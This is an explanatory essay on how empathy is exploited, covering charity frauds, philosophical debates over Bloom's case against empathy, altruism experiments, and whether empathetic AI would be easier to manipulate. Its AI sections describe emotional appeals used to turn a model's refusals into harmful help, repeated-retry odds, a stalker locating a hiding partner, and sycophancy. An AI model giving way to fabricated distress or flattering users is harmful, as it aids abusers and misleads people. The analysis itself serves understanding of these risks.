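# Exploiting empathy: emotional appeals to people and to AI systems

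## Empathy, sympathy and what it means to exploit them

Empathy is a loose everyday term for several ways in which people respond to the thoughts and feelings of others. It leads people to give money, time and shelter to those who suffer, so swindlers, sham charities and propagandists invent suffering, or use other people's, to get what they want. Since chatbots came into wide use, the subject has also included appeals to AI systems. The language models behind chatbots decline some requests as harmful, and the way a user frames a request can change whether a model declines it. Some people conclude that an AI built to be empathetic would be easier to manipulate, while others expect it would be harder.

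In 2012 Amanda Riley, then of San Jose, California, began telling people that she had Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. She wrote about her treatment on a blog and on social media, shaved her head, and asked readers to help with the medical bills. Over seven years, 349 people and organisations gave her $105,513. According to *Woman formerly of Bay Area sentenced to five years in prison* (2022), a notice from the US tax agency (IRS), which helped uncover the scheme, Riley was never ill, had no medical bills, and lived on the money. A federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison and ordered her to repay all of it.

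Saying that Riley exploited "her readers' empathy" is too vague to be very useful, because readers could have sent her the same $50 for different reasons. One might have cried over the blog. Another might have felt little but thought that a sick woman should not have to worry about bills. A third might have paid because the posts had become hard to bear.

### Four responses to someone else's suffering

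Part of the confusion comes from the word's history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English only in 1909, to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), and until then people had used "sympathy" for most of the same phenomena. Later researchers used "empathy" for quite different things. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, defines it as both the ability and the tendency to share and understand other people's inner states, and treats it as a set of related but distinct components.

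The encyclopedia uses the funeral of a friend's child to separate the bundle into four responses. A guest grows sad because the parents are sad. This is affective empathy, feeling something like what another person feels because that person feels it. The guest also works out what the parents must be going through, perhaps that they dread going home to the child's empty room. This is cognitive empathy, understanding what another person thinks or feels without necessarily sharing it. The guest cares about the parents and wants things to get better for them, which is empathic concern, also called sympathy or compassion. The guest may also find the funeral hard to sit through and want to leave. This is personal distress, discomfort that a person feels at another's suffering and wants to end.

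At a real funeral these responses tend to occur together, and early researchers often failed to separate them, but they can occur separately. An experienced undertaker may read a family's state of mind very accurately while feeling little of their grief, and may still care that the day goes well for them. A guest who takes on too much of the parents' grief may be too overwhelmed to pay the parents any attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the link between affective empathy and sympathy contingent for this sort of reason: shared feeling can lead to concern or to distress, and a fairly detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough for concern on its own.

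The most useful difference between personal distress and empathic concern, for understanding fraud, is what satisfies them. Personal distress ends when the sufferer is out of sight, or when the onlooker has done something and can stop thinking about it. Experiments on altruism use this by giving people an easy way to leave the situation. Empathic concern is satisfied only if the other person is actually better off. A donor who paid Riley mainly to be rid of a bad feeling therefore got, in a sense, what they paid for, but a donor who wanted a sick woman to recover got nothing and had good reason to want to know whether she was sick.

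The person making the appeal also needs one of the four. In November 2017 Katelyn McClure and Mark D'Amico, a couple in New Jersey, opened a page on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe for Johnny Bobbitt, a homeless veteran in Philadelphia. McClure wrote that she had run out of petrol on the motorway and that Bobbitt had spent his last $20 to buy her some. Bobbitt was homeless, but the couple had made up the story about the petrol. "I had to make something up to make people feel bad," McClure texted a friend that evening, in messages that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) published. Strangers would have pitied a homeless man anyway, but the invented story gave them a reason to think that this one had earned their help.

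An FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's (2019) case against D'Amico shows the couple adjusting their appeal to their audience over the following weeks. When people began to wonder who would control the money, an update on the page assured them that Bobbitt alone would decide. D'Amico drafted another update about trusts in Bobbitt's name and told McClure to post it in two places so that visitors would see it wherever they looked. The page had raised only about $769 when a local newspaper first wrote about it. National coverage followed, and in under three weeks more than 14,000 donors had given roughly $400,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Burlington County Woman Sentenced One Year and One Day in Prison*. The couple put $25,000 into an account for Bobbitt, who by then knew that the story was false. They withdrew about $150,000 in cash, mostly in or near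 casinos. All three later pleaded guilty.

A fraudster uses cognitive empathy to guess what will move a stranger and which doubts the stranger will have next. Fraud that exploits a victim's empathy therefore involves empathy from both people, but the fraudster can be very good at this guessing without caring about anyone involved.

### When an appeal becomes exploitative

An emotional appeal is a request that works by arousing feeling, whether or not its story is true. Most such appeals are acceptable, so the bad ones must differ in something other than their use of emotion.

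Philosophers have proposed several accounts of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) places it between rational persuasion and coercion, and lists among its common tactics making people feel guilty and putting them into an emotional state that makes an action seem more appropriate than it is. One influential proposal, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits Riley well enough, but it fits guilt trips and nagging badly, since the target usually notices them. The most influential account, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery: the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that, by the manipulator's own standards, the person should not. Robert Noggle, who first proposed that account, returned to it in *Pressure,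 trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) because some clear cases involve pressure and no obvious trick. He argued that a single account can cover both trickery and pressure.

On the trickery account, making people feel pity is not wrong when pity fits the facts. Riley's readers, however, pitied a patient who Riley knew did not exist.

An appeal can also be partly true. The Kyiv Independent's *Sick Ukrainian children exploited in fraudulent charity campaigns linked to US, Israel* investigated online advertisements that showed a crying seven-year-old, "Daniel", in a hospital bed, with a plea for money to treat his brain cancer in San Diego. By 10 December 2025 the campaign displayed a total of €532,376 from 15,223 donors. The boy exists and is seriously ill, but his name is Daneil, he has leukaemia, and he was being treated in western Ukraine, with no plan to go to America.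 The reporters identified 11 children in such campaigns and spoke to four of the families, each of which had received less than $2,000. Pity for Daneil is appropriate, but the donors were wrong to believe that their money would go to him. A representative of Hope for Life, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, denied wrongdoing and said that 70 to 80 per cent of the displayed total went on advertising.

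Regulators describe a more ordinary way of exploiting empathy. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states acted against Kars-R-Us, a company that solicited donations for a breast cancer charity. They allege that the company raised millions and that only a fraction paid for screenings, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *FTC, Oregon and 18 Other States Act to Stop a Deceptive Cancer* (2025).

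Exploitative appeals often include some defence against checking. Riley forged doctors' letters, persuaded relatives to back her up and sued someone who doubted her. Almost all of the Facebook pages for the Ukrainian children were blocked to visitors from Ukraine, where the families might have seen them. Such defences are probably the most practical sign of exploitation, because an outsider can notice them without knowing whether the story is true. Urgency alone proves little, since real emergencies are urgent too. Resistance to checking is more telling because a donor's phone call would expose a swindler, but would take only some time and perhaps some dignity from an honest person in trouble.

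Some cases are borderline. Marocco (2026), in *$745K returned to donors after GoFundMe says elderly couple's daughter made up*, reported on a viral campaign for an elderly man in Texas. The organiser posed as a stranger but was his daughter, and GoFundMe refunded more than $745,000. The deception was about who was asking. Whether it wronged a donor depends on how much that donor relied on the organiser having no personal stake, and some would surely have given to the daughter under her own name.

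To a donor, an honest appeal can look almost identical to a dishonest one. In late 2025 Sam Weidenhofer, a 22-year-old Australian with millions of followers on TikTok, filmed Ed Bambas, an 88-year-old supermarket cashier in Michigan, explaining that he still worked because he did not have enough income. His wife had died in 2018 after a long illness. White (2025) reported in *22-year-old Australian TikToker raises $1.7 million for 88-year-old Michigan grocer* that more than 15,000 people gave, and that Weidenhofer handed Bambas a cheque for $1.7 million. Both this campaign and the Bobbitt page had an older or poorer man, a chance meeting with a younger stranger, a touching detail and an organiser who knew how to hold an audience. The Bambas campaign raised about four times as much. Donors to both presumably felt much the same things, so they could not have judged from the strength or sincerity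 of their feelings which of the two men would get the money.

### Pleas to a language model

People now make emotional appeals to AI systems as well, sometimes sincerely and sometimes to get an answer the system would otherwise not give. It is not obvious why these appeals would ever work.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across a vast amount of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Novels, letters and forum threads contain many examples of people begging and others relenting. To predict such writing well, the model has to learn to recognize who is upset and how others tend to respond. At this stage, the model does not consistently refuse any kind of request, and will continue instructions for making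 a poison much as it continues a recipe for soup.

The second stage trains the model on preferred answers. Developers typically show it sample conversations first, then have it produce several answers to the same request. Human raters, or another model working from written principles, pick the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. When the request is harmful, the chosen answer is usually a refusal, so the model learns to refuse. Developers may also put separate filters around a model, but the refusal itself is a tendency that spreads from the training examples to similar requests, and it is not guaranteed.

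Raters also tend to prefer answers that are kind and useful to a person in trouble. A harmful request that comes with a story of bereavement resembles both the training examples where the good answer declined and those where it helped. Whether a model declines or helps will vary with the model and the wording, and researchers have measured how often each happens.

The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of a set of test requests that a model declines. If a model declines 92 of 100 harmful requests but only 70 when the same requests come with a sad story, that suggests the story matters. Models choose their words partly at random, however, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. The refusal rate also doesn't distinguish useless answers from dangerous ones. A model that declined everything would score 100 per cent but help nobody, so careful testers also measure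 over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

A plea can change a model's answer even if the model feels nothing. The answer depends on all the text the model is given, so adding a plea shifts the probabilities of the words that follow, as a change of language or a more formal tone would. A drop in refusals when users plead is therefore not evidence for or against models having feelings of any kind.

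"Adding empathy" to an AI system could therefore mean several things. Developers could make a model better at recognising what a user feels, which is the machine counterpart of cognitive empathy. They could train it to answer in a warm voice that echoes the user's mood, which outwardly imitates affective empathy. They could train it to give weight to how the user and anyone else affected will fare, which is closer to concern. A model rewarded in training for keeping users pleased may also give way to a complaint simply because doing so ends it, which is roughly analogous to personal distress. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's general tendency to agree with users or please them even when this makes its answers less accurate.

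What worries the critics is what computer security calls an attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can try to get into a system. Applied to people as well as machines, the term means all the points where someone or something can be manipulated into harmful action. For Riley's donors, these included the blog, the forged letters, the relatives who vouched for her, and the donors' own responses to illness. For a language model, they include the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any document or web page the model reads during a task.

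There are at least three views on whether adding empathy to AI would make it easier to manipulate. One is that it must, because people can fake any feeling that would move a system to act. A second is that empathy is mainly a safeguard, because an agent that cares about people has a reason not to harm them, whatever the user says. The third is that how much an agent cares is separate from how easily it gives in, so a developer could make it care more without making it give in more easily.

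## The view that empathy is a weakness others can use

*Against Empathy*, a 2016 book by the psychologist Paul Bloom, is the fullest defence of the view that empathy is a weakness. Bloom objects to using affective empathy, which he usually calls emotional empathy, as a moral guide. He thinks that people who feel another's pain make worse decisions about whom to help. He does not oppose kindness, and he regards cognitive empathy as a form of intelligence, as useful to con men as to good people. In a talk that year, Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), he also credits affective empathy with much of the pleasure of fiction, sport, sex and raising children.

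### Bloom's argument

In *Is empathy overrated?*, Bloom (2017) begins by arguing that limited attention lets people feel what only one other person feels at a time, or perhaps two. He invites readers to test this by trying to feel what someone in trouble feels, then adding a second person with different troubles, a third, and so on up to a million. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one spot brightly and leaves the rest dark.

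People also empathize much more easily with some others, mainly those who are near, similar to themselves, attractive and not frightening. Bloom describes a European experiment in which male football fans lay in a brain scanner and watched another man receive electric shocks. When the fans believed he supported their own team, the regions that had responded to their own pain became active. That response dropped when they believed he supported a rival, and regions associated with pleasure became active instead. The scans don't show whom the fans would have helped.

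Empathy barely responds to numbers. In 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, and Bloom admits that he had never thought about them until he looked up the figure. Strangers sent Newtown so many presents that the town needed hundreds of volunteers to store them, and the presents kept arriving after officials asked people to stop. The fairly wealthy town also received millions of dollars, some of it from much poorer places. The identifiable victim effect is psychologists' name for the claimed tendency to give more to one specific victim than to unnamed or numerous ones.

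Ignoring numbers does more damage when helping one person means that others die. Bloom imagines a faulty vaccine that makes an eight-year-old, Rebecca Smith, extremely sick. If the vaccination programme stopped, a dozen other children would die. Anyone who watches Rebecca and listens to her family will want to stop the programme, but they can't feel for the dozen in the same way because nobody can say which children would die.

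If people respond strongly to the victim they see and hardly at all to the others, whoever chooses the victim has much control over how they respond. In 1987 Willie Horton, a convicted murderer whom Massachusetts had let out of prison on temporary leave, raped a woman after tying up her fiancé. Opponents of the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, used the case against him when he ran for president and lost. Yet a report at the time found that reoffending in Massachusetts had fallen in the 15 years after the leave programme began, and that prisoners who had taken part reoffended less than those who had not. Officials may have picked safer prisoners for leave, so the report doesn't prove that the programme worked. But the campaign against Dukakis would probably have been as effective even if the programme had prevented attacks, because voters could not have pictured the people it protected.

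Horton's victims were real, so Bloom's worry extends beyond frauds like Amanda Riley's. A true appeal can still mislead people about what would do the most good, and it can give someone a reason to cause the suffering. Bloom argues that money for child beggars in India and Africa supports criminal organisations that enslave and often maim children. He also repeats an account by the writer Linda Polman of warlords in Sierra Leone who were asked why they cut off children's limbs. They answered, in effect, that they did it to attract foreign aid organisations, which came only where there was an atrocity and which the warlords then taxed. Warlords have reason to shift the blame, so the story is weak evidence about the war, but the incentive it describes is real.

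"Empathy can be weaponized, and it often is," Bloom told the Carnegie Council audience, citing politicians who use stories about victims to turn people against immigrants or towards war. In Social Science Bites' *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), he says that this use of empathy has become a larger part of politics since his book came out. He accepts that empathy sometimes does good, but he thinks the harm outweighs it and that compassion guided by reasoning would do better.

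A blunter version of the view has spread on the American right. Dalhousie University's *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous* (2025) discusses Elon Musk, who called empathy a "fundamental weakness" of Western civilisation, along with the pastor Joe Rigney ("the sin of empathy"), the podcaster Allie Beth Stuckey ("toxic empathy") and the marketing professor Gad Saad ("suicidal empathy"). Bloom's argument does not especially favour their politics, since some of his main examples of exploited empathy are stories about crimes by immigrants. The Bulwark's *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics* criticises Saad but grants that exploitative people can easily manipulate concern.

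### Prinz's argument

Before Bloom, the philosopher Jesse Prinz had argued that morality does not depend on empathy. This supports Bloom against someone who accepts all his examples but replies that without empathy people would have no morality to distort. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) agrees with David Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but denies that the feelings are empathetic. The victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and despairing, while an onlooker who condemns the robbery feels angry with the robber. People also condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it hurts.

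Prinz considers several other ways morality might depend on empathy, including the possibility that children need it to learn right from wrong. Psychopaths lack empathy and have a poor grasp of morality, which seems to support this. Prinz points out that psychopaths also feel unusually little fear and sadness, and that punishment works on a child largely through those emotions. This rival explanation doesn't refute the first, but it makes psychopaths poor evidence that empathy is necessary.

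Prinz grants that empathy is sometimes a useful guide even if it isn't necessary, for example when a speaker sees from a friend's hurt expression that a joke was cruel. But he thinks it is unreliable as a general guide, partly because it is "easily manipulated". He cites research in which mock jurors chose harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants showed regret. Jurors ought to care about how badly the defendant harmed the victim and whether he was responsible. A display of emotion may mostly reflect how expressive someone is, and people can rehearse it.

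The jury research supports the weakness view more directly than the evidence about numbers or distance, because it shows people responding to signs of suffering or remorse that may have little to do with the facts. But it fits badly with another of Prinz's claims, that empathy does not motivate people very much. He says people may give loose change to a homeless person in distress but won't buy him lunch. Persson and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that empathy can only lead people astray if it moves them. Riley's donors gave an average of about $300 each, much more than loose change, although nobody knows how much of it they gave because they shared her supposed feelings.

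### Whether empathy is the culprit

Many of Bloom's critics say that what he attacks is too narrow to count as empathy. Marianne LaFrance, replying to him in the magazine *Boston Review*, distinguishes putting yourself in a person's shoes from sharing that person's feelings. She grants that the bad consequences probably follow if empathy means what Bloom says it means. Bloom answers that he doesn't mind what anyone calls it. Many people do believe that feeling others' pain is the core of morality, and he rejects that belief. He says he is in favour of the things his definition leaves out, so it would be odd to fault him for not attacking them.

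A better objection is that Bloom blames empathy for mistakes that have other causes. He concedes that Sandy Hook drew attention partly because it was a single, unusual event, whereas the killings in Chicago happened steadily. Novelty attracts attention whether or not people share the victims' feelings. He also attributes the unwanted presents to "empathic concern", which he recommends elsewhere. Persson and Savulescu argue that compassion and concern have the same faults as empathy, because people feel more of both for those they know than for strangers, and more for one identifiable person than for an anonymous crowd. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2017), in *Commentary: Empathy and its discontents*, likewise conclude that people should be "equally discontent" with empathy and compassion.

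Persson and Savulescu think the real fault is that people fail to direct their empathy. They define empathy as imagining what another person feels, which people can do on purpose. Someone who recoils from a dirty stranger can reflect that the dirt doesn't make the stranger's suffering any less bad, and then try to imagine that suffering. With a large group, people can imagine one member's suffering and remind themselves that everyone else's is just as real. Persson and Savulescu admit that this won't make anyone's concern fully proportionate, but they worry that people without empathy might not care about anyone at all.

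Bloom replies that people can care about others without sharing their feelings. It makes sense to feel compassion for millions of malaria victims, he says, but not to feel the pain of all of them. He relies on experiments by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, who worked with the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. By Bloom's account, empathy and compassion activated different parts of the brain, and compassion led to more helping while empathy wore people out. In his final response to the critics in Boston Review, he calls the idea that the two are inseparable "almost surely mistaken". He also points to effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, often for people they will never see.

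This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would care without affective empathy, but a weaker answer to the charge that compassion is also biased, because someone can care about strangers in general and still send money to the one in the photograph. A reader of Riley's blog who gave $50 out of concern lost as much as one who cried and gave $50. If Bloom's critics are right, affective empathy is less to blame than he thinks, but the weakness extends beyond it, since swindlers can exploit concern too.

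### The argument applied to AI

An argument that empathy would make AI easier to exploit therefore needs to assume only that signs of suffering affect what a model agrees to do. It has four premises:

1. An empathetic system gives weight to apparent suffering, so it is more willing to grant a request that comes with signs of distress than the same request without them. (Conceptual)
2. The added weight is sometimes enough to turn a refusal of a harmful request into help. (Empirical)
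3. Apparent suffering is cheap to fake in text. (Empirical)
4. A model meets millions of users, and any of them can try again after a refusal. (Empirical)

It follows that people who want harmful help can exploit the added weight, and can do so at scale.

The first premise is conceptual because it stipulates what "empathetic" means. Whether a particular chatbot is empathetic in this sense is an empirical question, and a caring tone is not enough to show that it is. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including Bloom, 2024) describes trying ChatGPT on prompts based on classic psychology experiments. In one of those experiments, people who had imagined a sick child's feelings became more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need. ChatGPT expressed empathy but would not give anyone unfair priority, citing fairness. These informal tests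 of an early chatbot did not involve harmful requests, but they suggest that a model can sound empathetic without fitting the first premise.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. If a model refused every dangerous request no matter how sad the story, giving extra weight to suffering would only affect requests where helping does little harm. But Bloom's argument gives a reason to expect worse, because the user decides whose suffering the model reads about, much as Dukakis's opponents decided which victims voters heard about. A man trying to find a former partner who is hiding from him can describe his heartbreak at length, but she isn't in the conversation, so even a model that gave everyone's suffering equal weight would know only his side.

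The third premise is less open to dispute. Riley had to keep up her story for years, but a user can type a false claim of bereavement in under a minute. Prinz's jurors could at least see a person's emotional reactions, whereas a text-only model has only the user's words. An honest user may have no better way to prove their distress is real than a liar has.

The fourth premise is right about scale. Inzlicht and colleagues report that Replika, a companion chatbot, had about 2 million users. A swindler who relies on a sympathetic bank clerk has to find another when that clerk leaves, but the same model answers every user, so a story that works for one user may well work for others.

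If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that a sad story raises *p* from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10 per cent to 26 per cent. Over 500 attempts, it is above 99 per cent with or without the story. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that firmly refuses a request will tend to keep refusing it, and a company can suspend an account that keeps asking. But on these assumptions, the story makes the most difference to people who try only a few times, and very little to an attacker who can keep trying.

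## The view that empathy makes people and machines safer

Amanda Riley's donors lost money because they cared about a woman they believed was sick. People who regard empathy as a safeguard point out that the donors would have lost nothing if Riley had cared enough about them to stop. They also argue that a machine with no concern for anyone has no reason of its own to refuse to help a swindler. Their view assumes that concern makes people look after others even when it would be easier not to, and that engineers can build something similar into a machine. There is much better evidence for the first assumption than for the second.

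### Whether people help only to feel better

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent much of his career on the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic emotion gives people a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991). Batson uses "empathy" to mean empathic concern, so his hypothesis is compatible with Bloom's criticism of shared feeling. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) contrasts the hypothesis with La Rochefoucauld's maxim that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. If La Rochefoucauld was right, concern is a poor safeguard, because someone who only wants to stop feeling bad can look away instead of helping.

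Researchers can't settle this by asking people why they helped, since people often don't know or won't say. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a popular account of the research, describes how experimenters can instead give people an easier way than helping to end their own discomfort, and see who still helps. Similarly, if a student still takes an interest in a teacher after the grades are in, a better grade was not the real goal.

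Batson and four colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1981. Each of 44 women watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive a series of electric shocks. The researchers had told half the women that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which tends to increase concern, and the other half that she was very different. They had also told half of each group that they could leave after the second shock trial, and the rest that they would have to watch to the end. Elaine took the shocks badly and explained that a childhood accident had left her afraid of them. The researchers then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. The table gives the share who agreed.

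| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (more concern) | 91% | 82% |

In the top row, most observers helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left if they could. This is how people behave when they want to end their own distress. When observers in the bottom row could leave, hardly any did. Each cell contains only 11 women, so the 18 per cent is two people, but according to In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic have produced consistent results.

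Robert Cialdini, another psychologist, argued instead that watching someone suffer makes people sad. Leaving the room doesn't relieve that sadness, but helping might, because most people have learned to associate it with thanks and approval. On this negative-state relief model, the women in the bottom row stayed to cheer themselves up. In an early experiment, Cialdini and colleagues lowered people's mood, and those who then received something pleasant helped less afterwards. In 1987 his group reported that people who empathised with a victim also became sadder, that sadness predicted helping better than empathy did, and that these people helped less if they believed nothing could change their mood for a while.

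Batson's group replied in 1989 by leading some participants to expect that their mood would soon improve whether they helped or not. These participants had little reason to help just to cheer themselves up, but those who felt more concern still helped more than those who felt less. The group also tested whether concerned people help for the pleasure of seeing someone recover. In two of the experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*, participants could choose to hear news of a person in need, whose chance of having improved was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Their choices did not follow the pattern expected if they were seeking that pleasure. In *Mood Effects of Unsuccessful Helping*, participants tried to help someone and failed. When they had a good excuse for failing, those who felt little concern were not much bothered, but those who felt a lot became noticeably unhappier,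 which is hard to explain if they had only wanted to avoid guilt.

Psychologists still disagree about whether any of this is pure altruism. That may not matter much for the safeguard view, because even on Cialdini's account the concerned women helped when they could have left. A 2007 study by Jon Maner and Matthew Gailliot is more awkward for this view. They reported that once they controlled for selfish motives, concern went with willingness to help relatives but not strangers, and most of the people a swindler harms are strangers.

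The Elaine experiment also gives some support to the opposing view, that empathy makes people easier to exploit. Elaine was acting and no one received any shocks, so the women who generously offered to take her place had believed an invented story.

### Graziano's case for machines that attribute awareness

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, argues that machines need a version of what makes people social. His attention schema theory starts from the fact that a brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others, which is roughly what he means by attention. A brain controls an arm better if it has a simplified model of the arm, and Graziano proposes that it also keeps a simplified model of its own attention. This model leaves out neurons and signals and describes attention more vaguely, as a sort of mental grip on things. When a woman says she is aware of an apple, she is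 reporting what the model contains. The theory tries to explain why people claim to have experiences, and Graziano says it doesn't explain how anyone could have them in some further, non-physical sense.

People use the same model on each other, according to Graziano's *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017). For example, they expect Frank to eat a sandwich only if he is aware of it, and to be angry about a rude gesture only if he saw it. A machine with such a model could attribute awareness to itself and to the people around it. Graziano calls this capacity "the root of empathy" and thinks machines without it are sociopaths that would treat people as mechanical objects. He repeated the warning in a January 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted by Futurism, which calls a sociopathic machine that can make consequential decisions "powerfully dangerous". More recently, in a podcast episode summarised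 in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he argued that conscious AI would be a safer bet than "zombie AI", and that current language models have some of the pieces but lack a stable, automatic model of themselves.

The argument is weakest where it moves from attributing awareness to caring. Katelyn McClure knew that her readers had minds, and she invented the story about the petrol to influence what they thought and felt. Graziano's essay proposes testing a computer's grasp of other minds by checking whether it can tell a human from another computer, but a fraudster needs the same skill to avoid wasting time on bots.

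Graziano partly anticipates this. He says that human sociopaths may know intellectually that other people have minds but do not seem to perceive this automatically. Perhaps swindlers lack that perception too. But his argument for the attention schema is that it helps an agent control its own attention and predict what others will do, and an agent can want to predict people for all sorts of reasons. He would need to show separately that automatically perceiving awareness in others makes an agent kinder.

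Experiments on artificial networks haven't so far shown that empathy makes machines safer. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary results suggesting that a model of attention improves agents' social intelligence. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, gave some image-recognition networks an attention schema by training them to predict their own attention. They then trained each network to tell real records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. Networks were right 53 per cent of the time when neither the judging network nor the observed one had a schema, and 81 per cent when both did; guessing would be right half the time. In another test, two networks coloured in a picture together and shared a reward, which shrank when both picked the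 same pixels. Pairs with schemas earned an average of 2.04, against 1.76 for pairs without.

The setup favored cooperation because neither network could gain at the other's expense. If one could have gained that way, better prediction would presumably have helped it exploit the other. Most of the improvement in the first test also came from the observed network, because a schema made its attention easier for others to interpret. That is useful in a partner but could be a drawback in a system that people are trying to manipulate.

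### Giving a machine something to lose

In a 2023 article in Science Robotics, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and perform a suitable response. They say this encourages sociopathic behaviour because it leaves out affect. They propose making the machine vulnerable so that it has a motive to avoid doing harm. Crable's article for the University of Southern California, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, explains how this might work. Engineers would make certain internal variables stand for the system's "health" and have it try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says such a system must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

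Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the idea in small simulations. In the simplest, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each has an energy level that is either high or low, and a high level falls to low with a 10 per cent chance at each step. The round ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row. The agent's "drive", *D*, measures how far its energy is from where it should be, and it earns a reward whenever *D* falls. Yoshida and Man compared agents that could observe the partner's energy with agents whose drive included the partner's:

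*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

Agents that only observed the partner's hunger rarely passed any food, while agents with the combined drive passed it often. Agents with both the combined drive and the ability to observe were more selective, passing food when the partner was hungry. In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor and infer the partner's state from its outward expressions. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could only read the partner's state, and more than 2,000 when that state also affected the agent's drive.

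Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for an agent that looks after only itself, so information about the partner could not have changed what the agent did. Still, the simulation illustrates the gap in Graziano's argument by showing that an agent can read another's state accurately and have no use for the information except for its own ends. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same with a different kind of agent. Access to the partner's state changed nothing until Sanyal connected the partner's distress to the agent's own regulation, and disconnecting it stopped the helping. Even connected agents did not reliably rescue a partner when staying alive took more energy.

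Batson's experiments suggest a problem with this design. An agent that feeds its partner to reduce its own drive is acting on something like personal distress, the motive of the women who left when they could. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to leave, but in the formula, ignoring the partner would lower *D* just as feeding it does, so an agent that could switch off the connection would have a reason to do so. A designer would have to prevent that or give the system a goal that refers to the partner's actual welfare.

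The corridor simulation also didn't include deception. A fixed function set each agent's outward expression from its real energy level, so no partner could look hungry when it wasn't. A partner that could fake the expression would probably have got the food.

Building a machine that really was vulnerable also raises a moral concern, because the machine might suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of such proposals, mentions that this concern has led to a call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness research until 2050.

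### What indifference does to a manipulative request

The comparison with sociopaths is misleading in one respect. A sociopath who harms people usually wants something from them. A chatbot may have no goals of its own, but it works towards whatever its user wants. An indifferent chatbot is therefore most dangerous when its user already means harm, which is the situation that matters for exploitation.

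Suppose a system grants a request when

*c*(*B* − *H*) > *K*

where *B* is how much the request seems likely to benefit the user, *H* is how much it seems likely to harm anyone else, *c* is how much the system cares about people in general, and *K* is how strongly its rules count against the request. When no rule applies, *K* is slightly below zero, because developers build these systems to help.

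If *c* is zero, only the rules matter. The man looking for a former partner who is hiding from him may ask a question that no rule covers. An indifferent system will answer it however much danger she is in, but a system that cares about her may refuse because *H* is large. The best argument for the safeguard view is that developers can't write a rule for every harmful request, and concern can cover some of those they miss.

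By the same formula, the critics are right when a rule does forbid the answer but *B* seems larger than *H*. More concern then makes the system more likely to break the rule. The man can make *B* seem larger by saying that she would be glad to hear from him. If the system believes him, its concern for her becomes another reason to help him find her.

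## The view that one can care and still check the story

If a system believes the man who is looking for his former partner, it has made a mistake about the facts, and it could make that mistake while caring about her a great deal. On the third view, exploitation usually works this way. Feeling for someone is separate from doing what they ask, and a swindler succeeds when nobody checks the claim that connects the two. People often do one without the other. They take the car keys from drunk friends because they care about them, and a bored clerk may approve every application without caring about any of the applicants.

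### Rational compassion

Paul Bloom, who subtitled his book *The Case for Rational Compassion*, wants rational compassion to replace shared feeling. Out of compassion, people would aim to make others better off, and they would decide how by reasoning about harms and benefits. In the vaccine example, someone with rational compassion is sorry for Rebecca Smith but keeps the programme going for the sake of the dozen other children.

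Bloom mostly worries about true stories that distort people's priorities. Guarding against lies also requires checking the story, because good reasoning from a false belief still gives the wrong answer. A donor could have carefully compared Amanda Riley's supposed needs with those of other cancer patients and then sent her the money. But rational compassion gives the donor a reason to check, since a gift towards treatment does no good if the recipient isn't ill.

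### Training people to care without distress

Tania Singer, whose experiments Bloom relies on, and her colleague Olga Klimecki argue that sharing someone's suffering can lead either to compassion or to empathic distress, their name for personal distress. Empathic distress turns people's attention to themselves, while compassion makes them want to help.

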